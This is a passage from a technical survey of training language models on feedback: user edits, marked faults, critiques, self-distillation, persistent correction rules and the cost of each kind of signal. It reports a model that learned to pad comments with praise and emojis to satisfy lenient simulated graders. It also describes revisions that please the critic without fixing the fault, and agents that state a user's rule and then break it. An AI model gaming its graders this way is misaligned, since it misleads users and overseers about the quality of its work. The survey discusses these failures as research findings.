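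Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of the feedback by the fraction α of the possible improvement that the user makes. If the draft is worth 4 to the user, the edited version 7 and the best possible version 10, then α is 0.5. They prove that, over T rounds, the average gap in value between the best result and the one presented is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

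where ξ_t is the amount by which the user's improvement in round t falls short of the fraction α, R limits the size of the features, and w_* is the user's true set of weights. If users always improve the result by at least that fraction, the first term is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero, even though nobody ever supplies the best result. Weaker edits slow this down. A user who makes a quarter of the possible improvement instead of half needs four times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. Regular mistakes are worse, because the first term doesn't shrink if they continue, and a small α magnifies it.

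To see whether real behaviour gives this kind of feedback, they used records of 16 students answering questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top, then compared the new order with the old one using ratings from five other people. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the order hadn't changed, so a learner could skip them.

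The guarantee also holds if the user improves the result only on average. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) relies on this to let people correct a robot's movements without showing it the best movement.

In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended the method to language models by using DPO for the update. They simulated users with an expert model already trained on the task. One kind of user sampled several answers from the expert and returned the first that was even slightly better than the learner's. Another rewrote only the end of the learner's answer, and the learner improved even when this user changed just the last five tokens of a summary.

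Experiments compared coactive training, using the first kind of user, with training on ordinary preference labels, for which the learner writes both answers. GPT-4 preferred the learner's summaries to the untrained model's 67% of the time after coactive training, compared with 56% after training on ordinary labels. On a chat assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. Performance was about the same when many of the supposed improvements were worse than the draft. Late in training, the share that were worse passed 35% on summaries and 45% on the assistant task.

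Edits likely have the advantage because they can introduce something the learner would rarely write, such as a formal greeting. But the simulation favors edits, because the expert wrote whole new answers, except for the users who rewrote only the ends. Even a barely better answer could therefore reveal much about the expert's style, while a person who changes only two words reveals less.

### Marking faults instead of fixing them

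Even a small edit requires the overseer to write the replacement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead highlight the parts of an answer they like or dislike and choose reasons from a list. The learner then makes the repairs itself.

CH-Wang and colleagues collected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked in 277 answers. The model then received its original answer, the annotator's comments and the source document, and rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a new version of the answer, which became the preferred half of a pair with the previous version.

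In the email to Ms Okafor, an annotator might mark "Hey!" and "catch you there" as too casual and "Tuesday 12 May" as inaccurate. The assistant would change the greeting, date and ending in turn, producing three pairs of drafts, each with one difference. An ordinary comparison of two drafts might give only one pair with a dozen differences.

People compared answers from the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, a measure from chess, based on which model won each comparison.

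| Training | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 |
| First rewrite preferred to the original | 1525 |
| Final rewrite preferred to the original | 1612 |
| Each rewrite preferred to the previous version | 1634 |

The full chain's 169-point lead over ordinary choices corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval is very wide, from 4 to 247 points, but the gap was even larger with an automatic judge on 138 prompts. The chain's lead over the simpler pair of original and final answer could easily be chance. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the chain to 277 pairs, as many as the other methods had, its rating was still 1620, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rewrites rather than from having more pairs.

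Imitating the final rewrites had no effect, but the same rewrites were useful when paired with the original drafts. This fits Misra and colleagues' argument that the comparison with the draft matters, though 277 examples may be too few for imitation. The methods also differed in other ways. All the models trained on rewrites went through imitation first, but the one trained on ordinary choices didn't.

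Marking the passages took little extra time. Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they marked passages and chose the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose. Most of the time evidently went into reading. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the different marks don't mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had to mark every fault. If so, a developer shouldn't assume that an annotator approves of the text they left unmarked.

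Training with DPO on such similar pairs sometimes failed badly, so CH-Wang and colleagues used a related loss better suited to small differences. A step in the chain also isn't always an improvement. "Dear Ms Okafor, Project review's on Tuesday 12 May, catch you there!" fixes the greeting but mixes styles, which arguably makes it odder than the original.

### When people step in

The timing of a correction is also informative. If the user watches the assistant search the calendar and interrupts only when it opens the old entry, the search was probably acceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) apply this idea to robots in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and who could stop the arm and guide it themselves.

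Wang and Fitzgerald assume that the person's movement is better than what the robot was about to do, but not that it is ideal, since it may just be an acceptable way to recover. They divide the planned and corrected movements into 30 matching points and treat the corrected movement as preferable at each one. They assume that things were getting steadily worse before the intervention, so each moment in that period is preferable to the next. They then train a value function, which estimates how good the robot's behaviour is at a given moment, to agree with these comparisons.

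The comparisons from after the intervention were the best single source for inferring where the person wanted the robot to go. Comparing the movements point by point worked much better than comparing them as wholes. The comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point comparisons. A model that used both did about as well on each task as the better source alone, including for people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

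The assumption of steady decline is too simple for some tasks. Under it, the calendar search in the email case would count as a step in the wrong direction, although the mistake came later. Wang and Fitzgerald tried an alternative in which the value rises to a peak and then falls, but it did worse on their data. They also haven't yet used the value function to train a robot. Every run in their data contains a correction, so the results show how well the model predicts when someone will intervene, but not whether it can recognise a run that needs no correction.

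### Edits in deployed systems

Companies have described using all three readings, and the most detailed account is of imitation. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a model that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats the code now between those two pieces as the right answer. Another model shortens this to what a single suggestion should contain, and further checks remove errors and passwords.

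The main experiments used 50,000 such examples, less than 2% of the requests the system received in a day. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model was not just making fewer, safer suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

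Imitation probably works well here because programmers resemble Misra and colleagues' strong users. They need code that runs, so they usually keep working on it until it does. When they ignore the suggestion and write their own code, the example is a demonstration rather than an edit. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary "compromise", and a model that imitates it would learn the shortcut. During the five months, they also kept improving the filters and the mixture of examples, and they didn't try training on preferences, so the result doesn't show that imitation is the best use of this data.

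Meta used edits as preference data for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could improve the answer they had chosen, which ranks the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. For tasks with tools, annotators compared two possible messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. This stops an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the conversation, but the later steps then contain no examples of recovering from it.

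Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases versions of its coding model to users and converts their reactions into scores that serve as rewards in training, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. One sign of success is that the model's changes stay in the user's code. A summary on daily.dev reports that after this training, changes persisted 2.28% more often and messages from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so most scores apply to outputs from the current model or a slightly older one.

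## What happens when the overseer explains the fault and the model makes the repair?

In the email case, the overseer's critique points out the old calendar entry and the casual tone but doesn't give the right date or a better greeting, so the assistant has to find both.

### Training on the revision

Most pipelines that use critiques have the same steps.

1. The learner writes a draft in response to a request.
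2. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, writes a critique of the draft.
3. The learner reads the request, the draft and the critique, and writes a revision.
4. The developer may test the revision and discard it if it is no better than the draft.
5. The learner trains to produce the revision from the request alone.

Without the last step, the assistant would write a good email only after someone complained about a bad one. Song and colleagues describe this training as a way to "compile away" the need for feedback.

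In step 5, the learner can either imitate the revision or train on a preference for the revision over the draft. The trade-offs are much the same as for users' edits, except that the learner wrote the revision itself, so imitating it probably involves less unfamiliar phrasing than imitating a person's email.

The approach took shape in 2022, when Scheurer and colleagues, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had people comment on a model's summaries. The model wrote several revisions of each summary, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revision that best reflected the comments. The same year, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws in them.

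In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), revised the answer, and trained on the revisions. In a second stage, a model used such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but did not have to judge each answer for harmfulness.

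Newer methods often build critiques into reinforcement learning, taking them from error messages and users' replies as well as from dedicated critics. Some, such as *MulFeRL* (2026), still have the learner rewrite its answer, while others skip that step.

### Scoring the draft again after reading the critique

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the request and writes a draft. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. It computes how probable each token of the student's draft is given the feedback, without generating any text itself. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is on-policy distillation from a teacher that has more information than the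 student but is the same size.

In one example, a model had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback on its answer was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities changed sharply at the code that sets the end of the range and hardly at all elsewhere. The model could locate the mistake using feedback that didn't refer to any particular token.

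SDPO gives every possible next token v at position t the weight

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the request, f is the feedback and y_{<t} is the draft up to that point. Suppose the critique of the email changes the probabilities for the date as follows. The last column shows how one step of training on the method's basic loss would change the logits, again assuming that training adjusts them directly.

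| Date | Probability without the critique | Probability with the critique | Weight | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | −0.60 |
| "14" | 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | +0.49 |
| "13" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.11 |

The critique doesn't mention 14 May, but the calendar search results do, so the model can work out which date is right. Training can make "14" more probable even if the learner doesn't write it. A bad grade on "12" also raised the logit of "14", but only twice as much as that of "13", whereas here the ratio is about 4.5 to 1.

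Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's successful attempts at the same problem, if it had any.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO, from test results | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful revisions | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

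SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning on revisions, the older pipeline, needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of training steps. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because all its revisions came from the model as it was before training, while SDPO's teacher improved along with the student. The feedback also came from a random half of the tests used for the final score, which may have helped all the trained models.

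Successful attempts helped at least as much as error messages. After 60 training steps, SDPO scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the original draft to the teacher's prompt lowered the combined score to 44.5%. When the untrained teacher wrote new answers, 30% produced the same test output as the draft if the teacher had seen the draft, compared with 10% if it hadn't. A model that revises its own draft, as in the older pipeline, may therefore stay too close to it.

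A pass-or-fail grade teaches the learner nothing while every attempt fails, but an error message still may. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained it on each one separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53% of the time. Sampling from the unchanged model succeeded 42% of the time, and a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt succeeded 36% of the time. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers included only problems that at least one method had solved.

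On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the model never succeeded immediately after its first piece of feedback. The feedback must still have shifted its probabilities in a useful direction, since repeated updates eventually led to solutions. So a critique can help even if the learner can't yet make the repair. But the learner has to understand the critique. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

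### Grades and hints in users' replies

Users' replies to an assistant often contain a critique, though rarely a formal one. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a personal assistant on such replies. A judge model reads each of the assistant's turns along with the user message or tool output that followed. It looks for an evaluative signal, which indicates whether the turn was good, and a directive signal, which indicates what should have been different.

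For the evaluative signal, the judge gives +1 to a reply such as "That worked", −1 to a request to redo the task, and 0 to an ambiguous reply, which then has no effect on training. For the directive signal, the judge first decides whether the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". If it does, the judge condenses the correction into a hint of one to three sentences. The assistant's own model, with the hint in its prompt, then acts as the teacher, much as in SDPO.

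Every turn that the judge scores can provide a grade, but only some provide a hint. "Thanks, looks good" is clear approval but contains no instruction. Wang and colleagues describe hints as the sparser signal but give no percentages. The training loss adds the two signals with equal weight, and when a turn has no hint, the model trains on the grade alone.

In the main experiment, language models simulated three users: a student getting help with homework, a teaching assistant grading it, and a teacher writing comments. Each user had a preference that they didn't mention in their opening message. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the AI assistant's first reply to meet the preference three times in a row.

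| Training signal | Sessions needed, three users sharing a model | Sessions needed, one user per model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and directive | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Hints contain more information than grades, but when the users shared a model, training on hints alone took twice as long as training on grades alone, presumably because many turns had no hint. Adding hints to grades saved about four sessions with a shared model and about six with separate models.

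The choice of hint mattered a lot. The judge writes up to three hints, and the system picks the one that makes the teacher's most probable tokens overlap most with the student's. This avoids hints that call for text very unlike anything the student would write, which can make training unstable. Training a 32-billion-parameter model took 12.5 sessions with hints chosen this way, 16.1 with hints chosen at random, and 15.8 with grades alone, so randomly chosen hints didn't help.

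As in the example with the dates, it helped to adjust tokens the student hadn't written. Using the student's four most probable tokens at each position took 10.3 sessions, while using only the token it had written took 31.0.

### Wrong hints and unhelpful context

A model that writes its own critiques will get some of them wrong. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model finishes a task, then reads the whole run and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. One of the researchers checked 75 of these diagnoses from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles orders and returns for a simulated shop. Of these, 44 were correct, 7 were partly correct, 13 were wrong and 11 contained no useful advice, so 32% were wrong or unhelpful. A second annotator might have classified some of them differently.

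Some of the faulty hints relied on information that only became available later in the run. Others attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, or confidently suggested a fix without good evidence.

Liu and colleagues used the hints in three ways, training a 4-billion-parameter model on the shop tasks and on WebShop, a simulated shopping website.

| Training | Shop tasks solved | WebShop tasks solved |
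|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Imitating the action that the hint suggests | 29.1% | 46.7% |
| Converting the effect of the hint into a score for each turn | 31.4% | 60.1% |
| Scoring the original turn again with the hint in the prompt | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| GRPO, without hints | 33.2% | 65.0% |

If the learner imitates a wrong hint, it trains directly on a wrong action. If the hint is only part of the teacher's prompt, the teacher may still give sensible probabilities. Converting the hint into a score avoids copying the wrong action but loses the information about which tokens were at fault. The results fit this explanation, although the first two methods that use hints had only one training run each. The lead over GRPO is also small, at 1.7 percentage points on the 115 shop tasks. But this method needed only one attempt per task instead of GRPO's eight, which roughly halved the computing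 time.

Adding more to the teacher's prompt can make the learner worse. When the prompt included another model's complete successful run, training lowered the success rate from the untrained model's level to 22.5% on the shop tasks and 17.4% on WebShop. Liu and colleagues conclude that the teacher favoured whatever the other model had done, even where it didn't suit the learner's situation, which is a long-standing weakness of demonstrations. Successful attempts did help in SDPO's programming experiments, but those tasks took a single answer, and the learner had written the successful attempts itself.

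Raw tool output has a different weakness. It usually describes a symptom of the fault. In one run, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then searched for that customer's account. The tool returned only a message that no such user was found. Given this message, the teacher disagreed mostly with the customer's name, as if another invented name might have worked. Given the diagnosis, it disagreed with the decision to search at all. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, 2.2% of the teacher's disagreement fell on the tool's name with raw output, compared with 37.6% with a diagnosis.

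Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, also found that including raw output in the teacher's prompt helps only a little. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the shop tasks from 35.7% to 36.8%. When the prompt also included correct answers and labels of success or failure, the rate fell to 30.6%, so the harm came from this extra information.

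To fix this, they trained the model to predict what the tools will return as well as how to act, which raised its success rate to 43.2%. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the added training also made the teacher much better at the task, which suggests that the teacher had learned to interpret the tools' output. Training on predictions alone made the model worse than no training. The smaller model's figures for the untrained agent and for plain SDPO exactly match those Liu and colleagues report, even though the papers define success differently, so the matching figures should not count as independent confirmation.

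### Where to put the critique

In a long task, a critique may apply to only one or two turns. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where the agent sees the critique. For each failed run, a model wrote one piece of feedback and named the turn at fault. The agent then tried again, seeing the feedback either at the start or, after a replay of the earlier turns, just before the faulty one. Compared with trying again without feedback, feedback at the start raised success by 2.7 percentage points on BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions, and feedback just before the faulty turn raised it by 8.7. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks across several apps, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

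Yeo and colleagues then trained agents only on the turns the critic had singled out. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL v3 from 25.9% to 41.9%, compared with 30.8% when SDPO trained on the whole run. They argue that spreading feedback over every turn dilutes the correction, since most turns are either fine or result from an earlier mistake. In the email case, spreading the critique would also affect the calendar search, which needed no change. Their training result fits this argument but doesn't isolate dilution as the cause. The test of position is more direct, but it involved no training.

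The quality of the critic also mattered. Training reached 36.3% with raw output as the feedback and 48.6% with feedback from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. GPT-5.4-mini also judged 91% of the turns chosen by the learner's own critic to be relevant to the failure. Finding the faulty turn is easier than explaining how to fix it, and the judge here was another model, which may partly explain why this result seems much better than that for the hand-checked hints in the shop tasks.

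### Did the revision fix the fault?

A revision can satisfy the critic without solving the problem. If the user complains about an email's tone, the assistant might change "Hey!" to "Dear Ms Okafor" but leave "catch you there". When the user rereads the email, they will probably look first at what they complained about, so their approval is weak evidence that the rest is right.

The simulated users in *OpenClaw-RL* were especially easy to satisfy. The teaching assistant considered comments under 100 tokens too short, and the teacher looked for warm phrases such as "well done!" A model could pass both checks by padding its comments with praise. After training, one example comment grew from a bare statement of the right answer to several paragraphs of compliments and emojis. The session counts therefore measure how quickly the model learned to meet these standards, and are weak evidence of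 whether a pupil would find the comments more useful.

A better check uses evidence that the critic didn't supply. For the programming problems, this could be tests that weren't used to produce the feedback. The shop benchmark checks the final state of the database, so an agent can't pass just by writing a convincing reply. For the email, a program could compare the date with the newest calendar entry, and a second reader who hasn't seen the critique could judge the tone.

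It also helps to know what the learner would have done without the critique. Models sometimes improve an answer because they get another try, so Yeo and colleagues were right to compare each attempt with one that had no feedback. A developer could also give the learner a critique written for a different draft. If the revision improves just as much, the content of the original critique probably wasn't responsible.

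Scoring the draft again can create another false repair, because the teacher may know something that the student cannot find out. Suppose the critique includes the eight-digit reference code that was missing from the email. The teacher now gives those digits a high probability, and training pushes the assistant to write a code it never looked up. When the next email needs a different code, the assistant may write the old one or make one up. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this in maths and tool-use tasks by telling the judge to leave specific numbers and answers out of its hints. A useful training critique would instead tell the assistant where to find the code, or to ask for it.

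### Will the user have to say it again?

Even a genuine repair fixes only one email, and the user would also like the assistant to greet the next client formally. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents apply a correction to later tasks. They collected 142 cases from one user's records in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a preference the user had stated in a correction. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences, and six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of reminder.

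| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Agents broke almost half of the preferences even when the rules were in their prompts. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task.

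TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built in response, stores corrections as rules outside the model and doesn't train the model. It first decides whether a correction should last and where it applies, which a critique also often leaves open. "Too casual for a client" suggests a rule about emails to clients, but "too casual" could apply to everyone, including the user's friends. Where possible, the system also writes a check for the rule, tests it on examples, and later uses it to make the agent revise work that breaks the rule.

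In the main tests, simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks, then gave no corrections on new tasks. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one preference in 99.8% of rounds without memory, 49.8% with the relevant rules as text, and 34.7% with the full system. Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke at least one in 68.8% of rounds with the full system. Task scores were about the same as without memory.

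Corrections about the quality of the work carried over less to later tasks. In a separate set of coding tasks, simulated users pointed out problems in the agent's solutions. Lessons from 60 earlier tasks raised the score of the first submission from 36.4 to 38.2 for one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 for another. Unlike a preference about temporary files, which applies to almost any project, a bug in one program may never recur in the same form.

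Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their rules with training on the same corrections. The closest evidence comes from *OpenClaw-RL*, which compared training on grades and hints with a baseline that stored notes in Mem0. With one user per model, training took 15.0 sessions and Mem0 took 15.1. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model, taking 10.3 sessions compared with 14.5.

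## What does each kind of signal cost?

The corrections that Zhou and colleagues collected were free because they came from a user's ordinary work. Most developers have to buy at least some of their feedback. The price depends on how long the overseer's work takes, how much skill it requires and how tiring it is. Training also adds the cost of computation.

### Time and skill

Judging a piece of work usually takes less time than doing it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. On average, doing a task took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. A demonstration therefore cost about four times as much as a review.

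The experts reported their working times, colleagues checked them, and software recorded the review times. Patwardhan and colleagues priced both working and review time at the median wage for the occupation. Their experts had 14 years of experience on average, so the real costs are probably higher, but the ratio between them should be about right. It may understate the difference, because the reviewers were ranking two or more pieces of work, and judging a single attempt might take less time.

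Correcting an attempt can take longer than grading it or doing the task from scratch, because the overseer has to read the attempt first. GPT-5's work beat the human expert's on 39% of the tasks. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each attempt and 404 minutes redoing each of the other 61% from scratch, the average is about 355 minutes per task, only 12% less than doing every task without the model. Small edits would take much less time, so correction time depends heavily on how much of the attempt the overseer can keep.

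A job listing suggests a larger gap between doing and judging. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* offers accountants, marketers and other professionals $60 to $80 an hour to solve one task and then judge five models' attempts at it. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, expects the solution to take 3 to 10 hours and the judging about 2 hours, or 24 minutes per attempt. At those rates, a demonstration costs $180 to $800 and a judged attempt $24 to $32. The experts probably judge faster than they would if they hadn't just solved the task themselves.

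Hourly pay varies even more than time. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* reports an average of $31 an hour in early 2026, with pay ranging from $12 to more than $200, depending largely on expertise. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so a developer can sometimes hire less skilled people to grade than to correct. Mercor's pilot, however, has the same people do both jobs at the same rate, and requires them to have at least five years of experience.

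Lambert puts the price of an ordinary human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. A label from a model costs less than a cent. Even a small contract for human labels comes to around $500,000 over six weeks, and developers often throw out much of the early data. The labels work best on outputs from the current model or a closely related one, so they can become less useful if the developer isn't ready to use them. Lambert notes that human-written answers don't have this problem.

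Developers also need human-written answers less than they used to. When a stronger model exists, they mostly get demonstrations from it, and they now pay people mainly for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### Paying once for a grader

A developer can also pay an expert to build a grader, such as a set of tests or a rubric, and use it to grade any number of attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell tasks for reinforcement learning. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, including the grader, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The simulated software that an agent works in costs extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack.

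Much of this money goes on many rounds of checking that a high score means the agent actually did the task. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this expense because it needs only one good run. One interviewee therefore considered it more practical when good runs are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

Rubrics can take less work to produce because a model can write them. But the best rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment came from a model that had a reference answer. Someone had to supply that answer, so a good rubric may still require a demonstration.

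### Mental effort

Some kinds of feedback are more tiring than others, and tired people tend to give worse data. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four kinds of feedback in a study of 144 online workers. Half taught a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon, and half taught a program to caption pictures.

| Name in the study | Moon landing | Captions |
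|---|---|---|
| Showing | Land the craft using the keyboard | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing | Give a video of an attempt a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating | Mark the best part of a video | Mark the parts of the picture that best justify a caption |

Each person answered five questions of each of the four kinds. In both tasks, they rated evaluating as the most effort, and it also took them the longest. Showing and categorizing were among the easiest.

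Koppol and colleagues used "evaluating" to mean finding which part of an attempt deserved credit, so this result doesn't show that correcting is less tiring than grading. They called giving a score "categorizing" and choosing between two outputs "sorting". People found sorting harder than giving a thumbs up or down in the moon landing task, where sorting meant watching two videos, but the difference in effort wasn't significant for captions. The researchers also class corrections as a form of evaluating, though they didn't test any.

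So the main result doesn't apply to comparing two texts. It is more relevant to marking faults in a text, though marking faults took CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators little extra time. The finding that it is easy to show an AI system what to do doesn't apply to long tasks either, because typing one word is very different from writing a report.

The evidence on effort is also mixed. Koppol and colleagues measured effort a second way, by having participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. In the caption task, participants reacted fastest while evaluating, the opposite of what their ratings would suggest. The researchers think people may have had more chance to watch the circle because evaluating took so long.

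### How to split a budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used over 1,000 training runs to study how a developer should split a fixed budget between demonstrations and preference labels. They tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on summarising posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. Each model trained first on demonstrations and then on preference labels, mainly with DPO. The total ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them.

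With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, the best mixture usually contained more preference labels than demonstrations. The split mattered so much that, on three of the tasks, 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in maths. The untrained model often gave an answer without working, and DPO penalised it for moving far from that behaviour. Even 10,000 preference labels didn't reliably teach it the required step-by-step format. Maths results improved by 15 to 20% when Raghavendra and colleagues spent up to a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first.

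These comparisons treat both kinds of example as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues measured real prices by producing the maths data with GPT-4o, which cost $0.0023 per written answer and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per answer and $0.67 per label, and describe the ratio as between 1:1 and 2:1. The estimates actually give a ratio of 0.75:1 to 1.5:1, and are only a rough guide because they come from separate projects.

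They then recalculated the results for maths and instruction following at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most ratios, the best plan was still to collect some demonstrations first and then mainly preference labels. Demonstrations alone were best only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than labels. This fits Jeon and colleagues' simulation, in which demonstrations also helped most at the start.

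However, the price of a label doesn't include the cost of first training the model whose answers are judged. The maths answers that GPT-4o judged came from a Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. Those demonstrations would cost $2.30 in total at GPT-4o's prices, or $361,000 at the $361 each that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate for professional work. The experiments also used preference pairs prepared in advance, so they don't show how to divide a budget between corrections and scores on the learner's current attempts.

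### Computation

Raghavendra and colleagues could ignore the cost of computation because their models were small and the answers short. Training on 10,000 maths examples took an hour on a rented processor at $1.75, or about $0.0002 per example. (Their appendix prints $0.00001, which doesn't match those inputs.)

For agents, computation can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computation at $2,400 per task. This assumes 64 attempts at the task in each of five training runs, with each attempt using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic shows why learning a long task from grades is expensive, since each attempt costs $7.50 before anyone grades it.

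On-policy distillation can reduce the computation needed because the teacher rates every token. Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had trained on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. They compared two ways of raising its score to 70%, counting only the arithmetic operations each used after that starting point.

| Method | Operations by the student | Operations by the teacher |
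|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, up to 2 million prompts | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, about 77,000 prompts | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

If the teacher's answers already exist, fine-tuning on them uses compute only to train the student, and on-policy distillation uses a ninth as much. If the compute used to write the answers is also counted, on-policy distillation uses about a thirtieth as much. Thinking Machines also reports that it takes an eighteenth of the processor hours when the answers exist, because a teacher can rate many tokens in parallel.

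The fine-tuning figures are extrapolated, since Thinking Machines stopped at 400,000 prompts and assumed the trend would continue. The company also counted the operations of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, though the teacher it used had 8 billion parameters and did slightly better.

Thinking Machines cites results from the developers of Qwen3, whose model scored 67.6% with 17,920 processor hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation. In a more direct test, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher's performance with 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning had used.

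These savings leave out the cost of making the teacher. In the last experiment, a developer who wanted only one good model would have to pay for both the reinforcement learning and the distillation. The saving comes when several students share a teacher, or when somebody else has already paid for it. Large developers have such teachers. NVIDIA, for example, used more than ten specialised ones for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

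### How many grades must a correction replace?

Suppose a correction costs C, a grade costs G, and the computation for one attempt costs A. A correction is worth its price if it saves the developer more than

$$N = \frac{C}{G + A}$$

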